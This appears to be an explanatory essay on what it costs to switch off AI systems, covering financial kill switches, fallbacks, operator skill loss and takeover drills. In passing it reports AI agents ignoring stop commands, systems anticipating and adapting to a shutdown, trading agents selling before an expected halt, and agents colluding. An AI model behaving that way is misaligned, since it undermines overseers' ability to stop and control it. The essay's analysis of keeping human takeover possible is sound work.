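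If leaving an AI system on could cause a loss of 1,000, and stopping it would cause a loss of 10, stopping is worthwhile once the risk of the larger loss exceeds 1%. If stopping a second system would cause a loss of 200, the risk has to exceed 20%. An operator who puts the risk at 5% for both should stop the first system and leave the second one running, although both are equally dangerous.

How much a company loses by stopping an AI system depends largely on how much of the work its fallback can do. Suppose a system does work worth 20 a day, and engineers would need ten days to find and fix a fault. Stopping the system for that long puts work worth 200 at risk, but if staff can do 95% of it by hand, the company loses only 10.

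Now suppose that a tenth of the staff leave each year and the company replaces them, but only people who did the work before automation can do it by hand. The threshold then rises even if nothing else changes.

| Years since automation | Share of the work staff can do by hand | Cost of stopping | Risk above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 10 | 1% |
| 3 | 69% | 61 | 6.1% |
| 7 | 45% | 109 | 10.9% |
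| 20 | 12% | 177 | 17.7% |

The system became harder to switch off, though nobody at this company decided to make it so. Managers filled each vacancy, the new people were probably good at their jobs, and the results stayed the same.

Growth can have a similar effect even if nobody loses a skill. If the company uses the system to double its work to 40 pieces a day, and staff can still do 19 a day by hand, a ten-day stop leaves (40 − 19) × 10 = 210 pieces of work undone. The threshold is then 21%, or 10.5% if the possible loss has doubled too.

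An operator with no fallback may therefore be right to tolerate a high risk. If stopping costs 200 and the risk is 10%, leaving the system on is cheaper, with an expected loss of 100. A company that had kept its fallback could have stopped for 10, so the fallback would have been worth 90. If this happens once in ten years, the company could justify spending up to 9 a year on the fallback.

The rule holds only if stopping prevents the whole loss. If half the damage has already happened, a stop that costs 200 is worthwhile only if the risk was above 40%. A stop command may also fail, as some users of AI agents have found.

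The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts everybody's losses. A company that would bear the full stopping cost of 10 but only a tenth of the loss of 1,000 will want to wait until the risk reaches 10% instead of 1%. An official who bears none of the cost of stopping might switch the system off too readily.

*p* is usually the hardest number to estimate. When automation hides a growing fault, the operator will underestimate the risk, and this may come after years in which the harm that stopping would cause has been growing. The rule also considers only stopping the system or leaving it running, although an operator can sometimes slow it down or remove some of its permissions.

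Workers may notice before their employer does how much switching off AI would disrupt their work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run experiments in which software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In 2026 it reported that some developers were unwilling to take part, or held tasks back, because they did not want to work without AI. Their reluctance does not show that they would be unable to do the work without AI in an emergency. But if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps them most, the experiment will underestimate how much they depend on it.

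### Why financial firms may not limit their dependence

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that managers will keep to limits they set in advance on what AI may do. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), he argues that people come to trust AI because it does simple tasks well, then give it harder ones until it has a job beyond its abilities. This resembles the Peter principle, by which companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do.

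Danielsson says that promises such as "We will always have a human in the loop" are not usually credible while AI saves a lot of money. In later slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson adds that firms that shun AI earn lower profits and pay their decision-makers less. Automation can also weaken oversight over time by removing junior jobs in risk management and operations, where many future supervisors would presumably have learned the work.

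Competition probably pushes firms this way, but they have not let AI act without restrictions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026.

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
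| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged in November that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the system. If so, switching those agents off would not yet cause much disruption. One survey can't show how long their use will stay limited, and the share of firms using agents is a poor guide to how well each could manage without them.

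### The choice to run or stay

Danielsson's argument about shutdown builds on a theory of how AI would behave in a crisis. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann consider financial institutions whose AI decides how to respond to a shock, such as a sudden fall in prices. They give a less technical account in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025).

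On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, a bank tries to make as much profit as it can at an acceptable level of risk. On the remaining day, a crisis threatens and the bank cares most about surviving. It can either stay, which means holding its investments or buying what others are selling, or run, which means selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding from other institutions.

A bank is right to stay in the market if the shock passes. If a crisis follows, the first bank to sell gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson's example is Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 owing money to several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Banks had good reason to sell first even before they had anything like today's AI.

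Each bank therefore has to guess what the others will do. The invented numbers below show what a bank's investments end up being worth to it.

| | Other banks stay | Other banks run |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | 100 | 70 |
| This bank runs | 95 | 85 |

This bank does better by doing what the others do, whether they stay or run. Economists call this strategic complementarity, because one bank's choice gives the others a reason to do the same. Suppose the bank thinks the others will run with probability *q*. Staying is worth 100 − 30*q* on average and running is worth 95 − 10*q*, so the bank should run when *q* is above 25%.

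Faster rivals make a run more tempting. If the others take days to sell, a bank that stays at first can still change its mind, but if they take minutes, prices may have collapsed before it reacts. If staying while the others run now leaves the bank with 50 instead of 70, it should run when *q* is above 12.5%.

Shared data and models make the banks' estimates of *q* more alike. With the same 25% threshold as before, the next table compares banks whose estimates are spread evenly across a range of 30 percentage points with banks that all make the same estimate.

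| Average estimate of *q* | Share that run if estimates vary | Share that run if estimates are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, after a small shock | 17% | 0% |
| 35%, after a large shock | 83% | 100% |

After a small shock, a few of the varied banks sell and prices dip, while the identical banks all hold and the market stays calm. After a large shock, a sixth of the varied banks stay in the market and may buy from the others, but the identical banks all sell, so none is left to buy. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, AI reduces ordinary volatility in this way but makes extreme events worse. They expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

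The calm periods can mislead the authorities, much as a steady heading misled the China Airlines crew. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that central banks mostly watch the more visible parts of financial markets and might conclude from the calm that AI only makes the system more stable.

### How far to trust the model

The model treats AI as a rational agent that pursues its objective, and assumes that firms let it act without waiting for a person. It also depends on different firms' systems interpreting a shock in much the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this because only the largest institutions can afford to build advanced AI models, the rest will buy from a few suppliers, and even rival models are trained on similar data.

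Firms that use the same model can act differently because their objectives differ. A pension fund that plans for decades, for example, has less reason to sell today than a hedge fund that owes money tomorrow. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a common view of risk can still push such firms towards similar decisions. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how firms set up their systems, which we can't work out from the theory.

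They also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, since every crisis is different and the data to learn from doesn't exist until it is too late. This is a good reason to worry about AI in a crisis, but it also makes the predicted run less certain, because a system that misreads an unfamiliar shock might stay when it ought to run, or do something the model doesn't include.

So far there is little direct evidence either way. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets full of AI agents and find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that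 trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### The dispute over a financial kill switch

If AI can speed up a crisis, an obvious safeguard is a way to switch it off. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) called for a kill switch for this reason in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They were mainly discussing AI that regulators might use to oversee the financial system. They thought a government should be able to turn such an AI off and "act independently of its advice if necessary", because it would behave unpredictably in its first crisis and officials could not question it about its reasoning as they would a human expert.

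In December 2025, Danielsson told a conference of bank supervisors that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off". Financial systems come to depend on AI to function, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Many AI systems also interact across institutions, and some may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

These positions are compatible, because the 2019 paper was mostly about a regulator switching off its own AI. The regulator would need staff who could still do the analysis, but banks could continue to make payments and lend. The 2025 argument also covers AI inside the banks, where switching it off would stop the banks' own work. In both cases, people need to be able to act without the AI, which becomes less likely the longer they rely on it.

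Suppose a bank uses AI to time its payments as money comes in during the day. Danielsson says the departments that manage banks' cash are already among their largest users of AI. If someone switches this AI off at noon, the bank still owes the afternoon's payments. If its staff can't send them in time, the banks expecting the money may suspect that it has run out of cash. Danielsson points out that when a market is under stress, people in it take an operational failure as a sign of insolvency, so switching off the AI to prevent a run could start one.

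The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members from banks, technology companies and universities raised the same problem at a February meeting. Some asked whether using a kill switch to stop a faulty system might also disrupt critical functions, such as payments across the financial system. Members also discussed how AI agents could act too fast for people to escalate a problem and order a stop. Others asked whether AI markets posed new risks compared with older algorithmic trading.

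Even an AI that never resists being switched off could cause trouble by acting before it happens. If it predicts that the authorities will halt trading once prices have fallen by 10%, it has a reason to sell when prices have fallen by 8%. Ordinary circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a large price movement, have the same problem. Faster trading makes it worse, because more firms can sell in the last few seconds before a halt.

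In a June 2026 speech, Breeden made a more limited case for studying a kill switch. She said the Bank's simulations could explore whether the authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across a whole market when malfunctioning AI makes it collapse. The simulations could also test whether markets are already resilient enough, and whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She did not propose turning off every AI system in a bank.

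The size of the possible loss supports her case. If a meltdown would cost a hundred times as much as a halt in trading, a halt is worthwhile when the risk of a meltdown exceeds 1%. This assumes that the halt would prevent the meltdown and would not stop payments too. Staff can still use their other systems during a trading halt, so it should cost much less than shutting down the AI that handles a bank's cash.

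The Bank's interest has since grown. *BoE suggests AI "kill switch" needed* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reported in July that the Bank was considering whether to require organisations to build kill switches into their AI. By the end of September its governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for one ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch inside each firm would let it stop one faulty agent without closing the market. It would be less useful in the run that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, because each system would be working properly and no firm would want to be the only one to stop selling.

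Danielsson and Uthemann prefer to change what the AI expects by having central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when markets reach set triggers. In the earlier example, suppose this support made staying worth 90 when the others run. Staying would then be the better choice whatever the others did, so nobody would have a reason to run. The AI would remain switched on, and nobody would need to take over its work. Banks may take more risk if they know help is coming, so Danielsson and Uthemann suggest conditions such as collateral agreed beforehand.

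Support of this kind would not help if the AI were faulty. A trading agent that keeps buying because of a software error will continue even if a central bank offers its owner a loan. The authorities may need a kill switch as well as this support, and the switch will be easiest to introduce while firms can still work without their agents.

### Two interruptions in 2026

People who use AI have already had to do without it for short periods. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding. Backspace's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) reports that Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. It attributes ChatGPT's failure to routing configuration errors and Claude's to infrastructure problems.

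A company that keeps a second AI service as a fallback may lose both at once. The two services may share a supplier, or when one fails, its users may move to the other and overload it. If each service were down 0.5% of the time and they failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. A shared supplier or a surge of users would make the real figure higher.

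There is little public evidence of what users did that day. Backspace, a South African company that sells voice and internet services to businesses, asks who picks up the phone when an automated helpline fails, but gives no example of a business where this happened. It also has a commercial interest in the question. Many users probably waited. Most office work can wait three hours, but a busy helpline would have built up a backlog.

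The US order against Anthropic's two most advanced models kept them out of use for much longer, for 19 days from 12 June to 1 July. Here too, little has been documented about how users coped. The models were so new, and Anthropic's others were still running, so even a withdrawal this long was an easy test of whether people could manage without AI.

Financial Institutions News called the order a "regulatory kill switch" that cut the UK off from the most advanced Claude models. British firms had no say in it. A government that weighs a risk to its own security against the harm a stop would cause may give little weight to harm abroad, which makes it more willing to order a stop than the simple rule would justify.

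The shutdown also went further than the order required, because Americans lost access too. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals. An official could therefore badly misjudge the harm from a narrow order if the company can comply only by switching off everything.

### What the rules say about stopping and carrying on

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals more with the power to switch a system off than with requiring someone to be ready to do the work afterwards. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can get credit. The company that provides the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar.

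Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to be able to do the system's job after it stops. A bank could have a stop button that halts its lending system safely but have nobody left who can assess a loan by hand. Applicants might be able to wait a few days. But the bank's managers would know how much a longer stop would cost the bank, so whoever is authorized to press the button might hesitate.

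The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, require a trading firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. The firm's continuity plan must include another way to manage its orders and positions, and the firm must be able to shut down its algorithms without causing disorder in the market. These requirements are easier to impose on a trading firm than on a hospital, because a firm that has cancelled its orders can usually stay out of the market for a while.

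A committee set up by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, put more emphasis on keeping services running. In 2025 it recommended that financial firms include AI failures in their continuity plans, have fallbacks, and test them in drills. The advice covers models that are getting worse as well as those that have stopped working. A firm that follows it will be able to switch off a faulty model with less disruption, whoever gives the order.

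Governments that want the power to stop AI themselves face a further problem, because an AI service may use a model in one country, a data centre in another and a backup in a third. A-Team Insight points out that a domestic shutdown order may reach only one of these. If the backup abroad takes over, the order will have achieved little.

An order to switch off a dangerous AI system can also stop other services, because the same data centre may run a hospital's appointment system. If authorities don't know which services depend on the site, they may have to choose between leaving the dangerous system on and shutting down much more than they intended. A-Team Insight recommends containing a problem in layers, which requires firms to keep inventories of their AI and of what depends on it. These inventories would also help firms estimate the harm from a shutdown in advance.

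Breeden has asked whether financial firms should have stronger backups for their core systems. One institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. Key firms might instead need completely separate standby systems, or the ability to rebuild a compromised system quickly from scratch. She raised these as questions rather than proposals, and was mostly thinking of cyberattacks, but the same backups would also reduce the disruption caused by switching off a faulty AI. If another bank could send the payments the AI normally handles, a regulator could order a shutdown without waiting until disaster was likely.

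## What keeps takeover possible

People lose skills when a machine does all the work, so one remedy is to give some of the work back. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. If a company found this laughable, she wrote, it had to provide simulator practice instead. Operators may like the idea more than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

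### Practising by hand

People can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one, which costs more, to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

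Airline pilots can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let them hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and sometimes perhaps the entire flight. The captain should decide when, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

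EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more cautious. It recommends that airlines carefully assess the conditions for practising manual flying on commercial flights and watch their flight data for any loss of precision. Neither document is binding. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

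Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, so the groups may have differed in other ways. These results are compatible with the earlier retention study, in which 747 pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well, because a long-haul pilot can fly well enough and still be less precise than a colleague who lands several times a week.

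Pilots may not practise flying by hand even when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Some respondents said that pilots avoid manual flying for fear that monitoring software will flag their deviations. The data that EASA wants airlines to use to keep practice safe can therefore discourage pilots from practising. About 30% of respondents admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually.

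### How often people need to practise

Medicine has better evidence on when to practise. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018), researchers randomly assigned people to practise resuscitation every one, three, six or twelve months for a year. In each session, people repeated two-minute attempts with feedback until they did it well. The monthly group performed best, according to *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students’ Transfer of Performance*. That group also had the most practice, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the benefit came from the shorter gaps.

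A review of training in resuscitating children, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found that as little as two minutes of practice a month could help people keep the skill. In a hospital with 1,000 staff, that would total 400 hours a year, plus the time to reach the training dummy. The review also found that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out, and it could not link the practice directly to patient outcomes.

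Chest compressions are a short physical task. Preparing a tax report or starting up a chemical plant takes much longer to rehearse, but a refresher need not repeat the whole job. A review of skill loss in high-risk industries, summarised by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), found that even watching a video can help. Less experienced employees gained more from practical exercises than from going over the task in their heads.

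A quick refresher can also make people look more recovered than they are if only their speed is measured. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope a year before. Their second attempt was about six minutes faster than their first and matched their old speed, but the quality of their work was still below its earlier level.

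### Switching off Chubby

Programs inside Google use a service called Chubby to coordinate their work, for example to agree which copy of a program is in charge. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large computer systems, explains that engineers sometimes take Chubby offline on purpose because it has been too reliable.

Google runs copies of Chubby in different parts of the world, so the global service very rarely failed. Other teams began to build services that could not work without it, as if it would never go down. When it did, their services failed too, often in ways the public could see. Marc Alvidrez, who wrote the book's account, blames a false sense of security.

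The engineers set a target for Chubby's availability. If real failures have not brought availability below the target in a quarter, they switch the service off for long enough to use up the permitted downtime. Teams that have come to depend on Chubby then discover that dependence fairly soon. A target of 99.95%, which Google has published for a different service, would allow about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. After 10 minutes of real failures, the engineers could switch the service off for another 55.

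Planned outages help teams find problems while there are still few of them. If teams add four unsafe dependencies a month, a planned outage every quarter exposes about 12 at a time. Without planned outages, an unexpected failure after five years would expose 240 at once.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Google, by contrast, planned outages of Chubby because other teams trusted it too much, and the engineers wanted those teams to build services that could cope without it. Such services don't need anyone to watch Chubby, so planned outages of this kind do little to preserve manual skill.

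Even a small test can go wrong. In Google's *Emergency Response*, another chapter of the book, engineers describe looking for hidden dependencies by blocking access to one test database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their procedure for reversing the change failed because they had never tested it. They restored access within an hour by another method, and now test the reversal procedure first.

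Meta runs regular recovery exercises and tracks which systems depend on which, to make sure engineers don't need a broken system in order to repair it (Meta, 2026). A similar check might have helped the FAA, whose backup communications failed along with the network they were meant to replace.

To find out who depends on its computerised medicine records, a hospital could ask one ward to work from paper while a nurse keeps the computer record open and steps in if something is missing. Switching off the whole hospital's records, even for an hour, would be too dangerous, but the one-ward test would not show what happens when every ward phones the laboratory at once.

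### Returning the task for ten minutes

People also stop noticing a machine's failures, but a short period of manual work can reduce this problem. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at detecting the system's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation.

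In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly did so. Both groups then detected more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. Testing continued for at most another 40 minutes, so the benefit may not last through a long shift. The result also concerns noticing failures, and someone who notices one may still be unable to do the work.

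Offices could do something similar. Interviewed in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (Athow, 2025), two of the researchers who studied the accounting firm suggest training without automation, group work on unusual cases, and regular audits in which employees must justify the software's output. They also recommend control points, where the system makes employees show that they understand what it has done. These proposals are untested. A control point could easily become a formality, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observed of operators who keep logs.

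Better displays can make it easier to see how hard the machine is working and what it will do next. But Bainbridge thought that if operators must follow a computer's individual decisions, it has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another way would be more efficient. She also warned that operators who are used to good displays may struggle if the displays disappear in an emergency. She supported a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel, so that operators would still have them if the computer failed.

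An operator can also take back just part of a task. A pilot can steer by hand while the automatic throttle controls the speed, and the FAA recommends practising several such combinations. This should help with the problem in the lunar-landing experiment, where people lost track of fuel and terrain as they took on more tasks. But a partial handover works only if the rest of the automation is still working, and, as with bumpless transfer, the operator doesn't learn from it what was wrong.

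### Keeping the old equipment

Practice is of little use if the tools for manual work are gone. American pilots mostly navigate by satellite, but the FAA keeps a network of older ground-based radio beacons in case pilots lose the signal. The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* explains that an aircraft could fly from beacon to beacon through the area without GPS, or divert to an airport where it can land without it.

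According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the network should let a pilot flying at least 5,000 feet above the ground reach such an airport within 100 nautical miles. AOPA also quotes a 2012 FAA document that called the likely routes "circuitous". The beacons are there to get aircraft down safely, and an airline could not run its normal timetable with them.

Even this modest fallback is hard to maintain. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in April that most of the beacons and related equipment were more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The FAA had no contract to buy replacement beacons and could not afford to develop a new model. One option was to take parts from other beacons.

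The FAA had switched off 215 beacons it considered surplus and extended the official range of many others, but it planned to close that programme in July 2026, partly for lack of money. It will therefore keep some beacons it had meant to remove, though it still has to find a way to maintain them. Pilots also have to remember how to use them, and the 747 pilots found it difficult to navigate without a map display.

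Paper records cost less, but they go out of date. If a ward prints its patients' medicines and allergies every four hours, the list will be two hours old on average when the computers fail. A weekly printout, like the one that helped Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde, would be three and a half days old on average. A delay that long is more acceptable for aluminium orders than for insulin records.

Spare staff are the most expensive fallback. The British reviewers rejected keeping 200 extra people for manual flight planning, who would have spent nearly all their time waiting. A fallback stays in better condition if people also use it for something else. Google's engineers regularly used their backup communications, which worked well in a major outage. Their emergency command-line tools also worked, but the engineers weren't familiar enough with them.

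### Rules that make firms test

A company may leave its fallback untested because a test costs money now and the failure may never happen. Financial regulators have therefore begun to require tests. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. The act also requires firms that buy computing services for an important function to have an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or doing it themselves.

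British regulators require banks and insurers to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service, including how long it could last. They must then test whether they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible disruption. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could.

It is too early to tell how much difference these rules make. An exit plan that takes six months won't help if a supplier has to withdraw a model the same evening, as Anthropic did. A bank could also pass the test by switching to another computer to restore a service in time, even if it has nobody who can do the work.

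Some researchers want companies to consider the fallback before they automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes scoring each job at a bank from 0 to 1 on four risks. One is the loss of resilience, which depends partly on whether people could do the work manually and how long the bank could wait. If the score for that risk reaches 0.70, a person keeps the job.

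The researchers' own example suggests that this threshold is too high. A loan-approval job with no manual fallback and three other systems depending on it scores only 0.61, so it passes. In their British version of the job, a person still supervises the AI, but only because of a separate score for regulation. The researchers also assume that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, but a machine that fails less often can still leave people less able to take over from it. They do add 0.03 a year for lost knowledge, but under a different heading.

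### The case against relying on people

All these remedies cost money, and some add risk, such as hand-flying with passengers on board. If people are slower or less accurate than a machine, it may be better to spend the money on an automatic stop or a second system. Practice can't make a person fast enough to deal with a reactor fault that develops in seconds. A second computer is also easier to keep ready than a team of people, who lose skill, change jobs and aren't always on site.

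The case for doing without human takeover is strongest where a system can stop safely by itself. A lift can halt at the nearest floor and open its doors, so nobody needs to know how to operate it by hand. But the stop has to remain safe until the repair is done, even when many machines stop at once. A single self-driving car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but Waymo's stopped cars in San Francisco delayed an ambulance.

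When work must continue, a second system can take over very well. *Emergency Response* describes another incident, in which faulty automation at Google sent the machines at all its small server sites worldwide to have their disks wiped. Engineers switched off their team's automation and moved the traffic to the large sites. Within an hour, users' requests were getting through again, although perhaps more slowly. The engineers then rebuilt most of the lost capacity in three days through a partly manual process.

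A second system helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Google's large sites survived because the company managed them very differently, and they had room for all the traffic. The British flight-planning backup ran the same software as the main system, so the same flight plan stopped both.

The table covers two systems that each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. How often both fail together depends heavily on how many of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both.

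| Failures with a shared cause | How often both systems fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

If an automated system fails 1 time in 100, an excellent backup machine that shares half its faults would leave the work undone about 1 time in 200. A person who takes over successfully only half the time would do as well, provided their failures are unrelated to the system's. But people can depend on the same faulty equipment as the automation. The pilots of Air France 447 had to use some of the same faulty airspeed readings that had made their autopilot disconnect.

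Shared AI suppliers make it hard to keep a bank's backup independent of its main system, because both may use the same underlying model or data centre even if different companies sell them. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, when a bank would need the backup.

Someone also has to maintain the second system, and people can become complacent about a standby they never use. If it breaks unnoticed about once in 1,000 days and engineers test it once a year, it will be broken about 16% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 1.5%. Somebody must know how to do those tests and what to do if both systems fail, so a second system reduces the need for human skill but doesn't remove it.

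### People as the source of the solution

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures, design and automation would not work without people who adapt. They say engineers have nonetheless used these methods to try to remove the variation in how people work. The case for replacing people often treats this variation as a fault, a view Hollnagel and Dekker reject. Designers and managers plan for work as they imagine it, but employees have to deal with what actually happens.

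In one example, hospital teams received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate setup of their own to create a screen that showed rapid changes in blood pressure. They called it the "normal" screen, although the designers had not provided it. An observer comparing their work with the manual might have recorded the setup as a deviation.

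Hollnagel and Dekker also point to evidence that breaking a rule can be safer in a situation its writers did not foresee. This is a good reason to keep people involved where failures are unfamiliar. In the British flight-planning failure, the software and its backup both failed on a valid flight plan, and engineers worked out how to isolate the plan. But improvisation can do harm, as when the Air France pilot pulled the nose up. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation needs limits, and they don't measure how often it helps. If they are right, a good drill should include a problem with no scripted answer, and managers should learn from what people did instead of only marking their mistakes.

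### A takeover test for a bank's payments

In this invented example, a bank uses AI to decide when to send large payments during the day, and wants to know whether its staff could take over if someone switched the AI off at noon. Sixty payments fall due each hour until 6 p.m., of which 12 are urgent and must go out within an hour. The payment network still works.

| Question | The bank's answer |
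|---|---|
| Who takes over? | The four trained people on duty that day |
| With what information? | A list of payments and deadlines, saved every hour on a computer that doesn't depend on the AI or its supplier, and the cash balance from the payment network |
| At what rate? | Each payment takes six minutes of staff time, including a check by a second person, so four people can send 40 an hour |
| For how long? | Until 6 p.m., when another team would have to take over |

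The staff first practise on copies of old payments, where a mistake does no harm. They then process real payments by hand on a quiet afternoon, with the AI ready to resume. The organiser tells them the week but not the day, and adds a fake payment with a wrong account number to see whether they check the details as well as type them. Nobody's pay or promotion depends on the result, since people who fear a bad mark may avoid practising.

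In the first test, the staff need half an hour to find the list and work out how much cash the bank has. By then 30 payments are waiting, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour, so 140 are still unsent at 6 p.m. But only six of the first 30 are urgent. Because the list shows the deadlines, the staff can send those six first and keep up with the urgent ones that arrive later. The bank passes the test for one afternoon if the 140 unsent payments can wait until morning.

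It would probably fail over a week, because the backlog would keep growing. Sending every payment on the first afternoon would take seven people. The bank could train three more, or agree with its customers which payments can wait. Four such tests a year would take about 96 hours of staff time, which is modest for a bank that sends large payments all day.

The bank should repeat the test because the answer will change. A year later it may handle twice as many payments, and its staff may have slowed to nine minutes per payment. Four people could then send about 27 payments an hour, just enough for the 24 urgent ones. If one of the four is ill, the others can send only 20. By about half past two, newly due urgent payments would wait more than an hour, so the bank would need a fifth trained person before it could safely switch off the AI.
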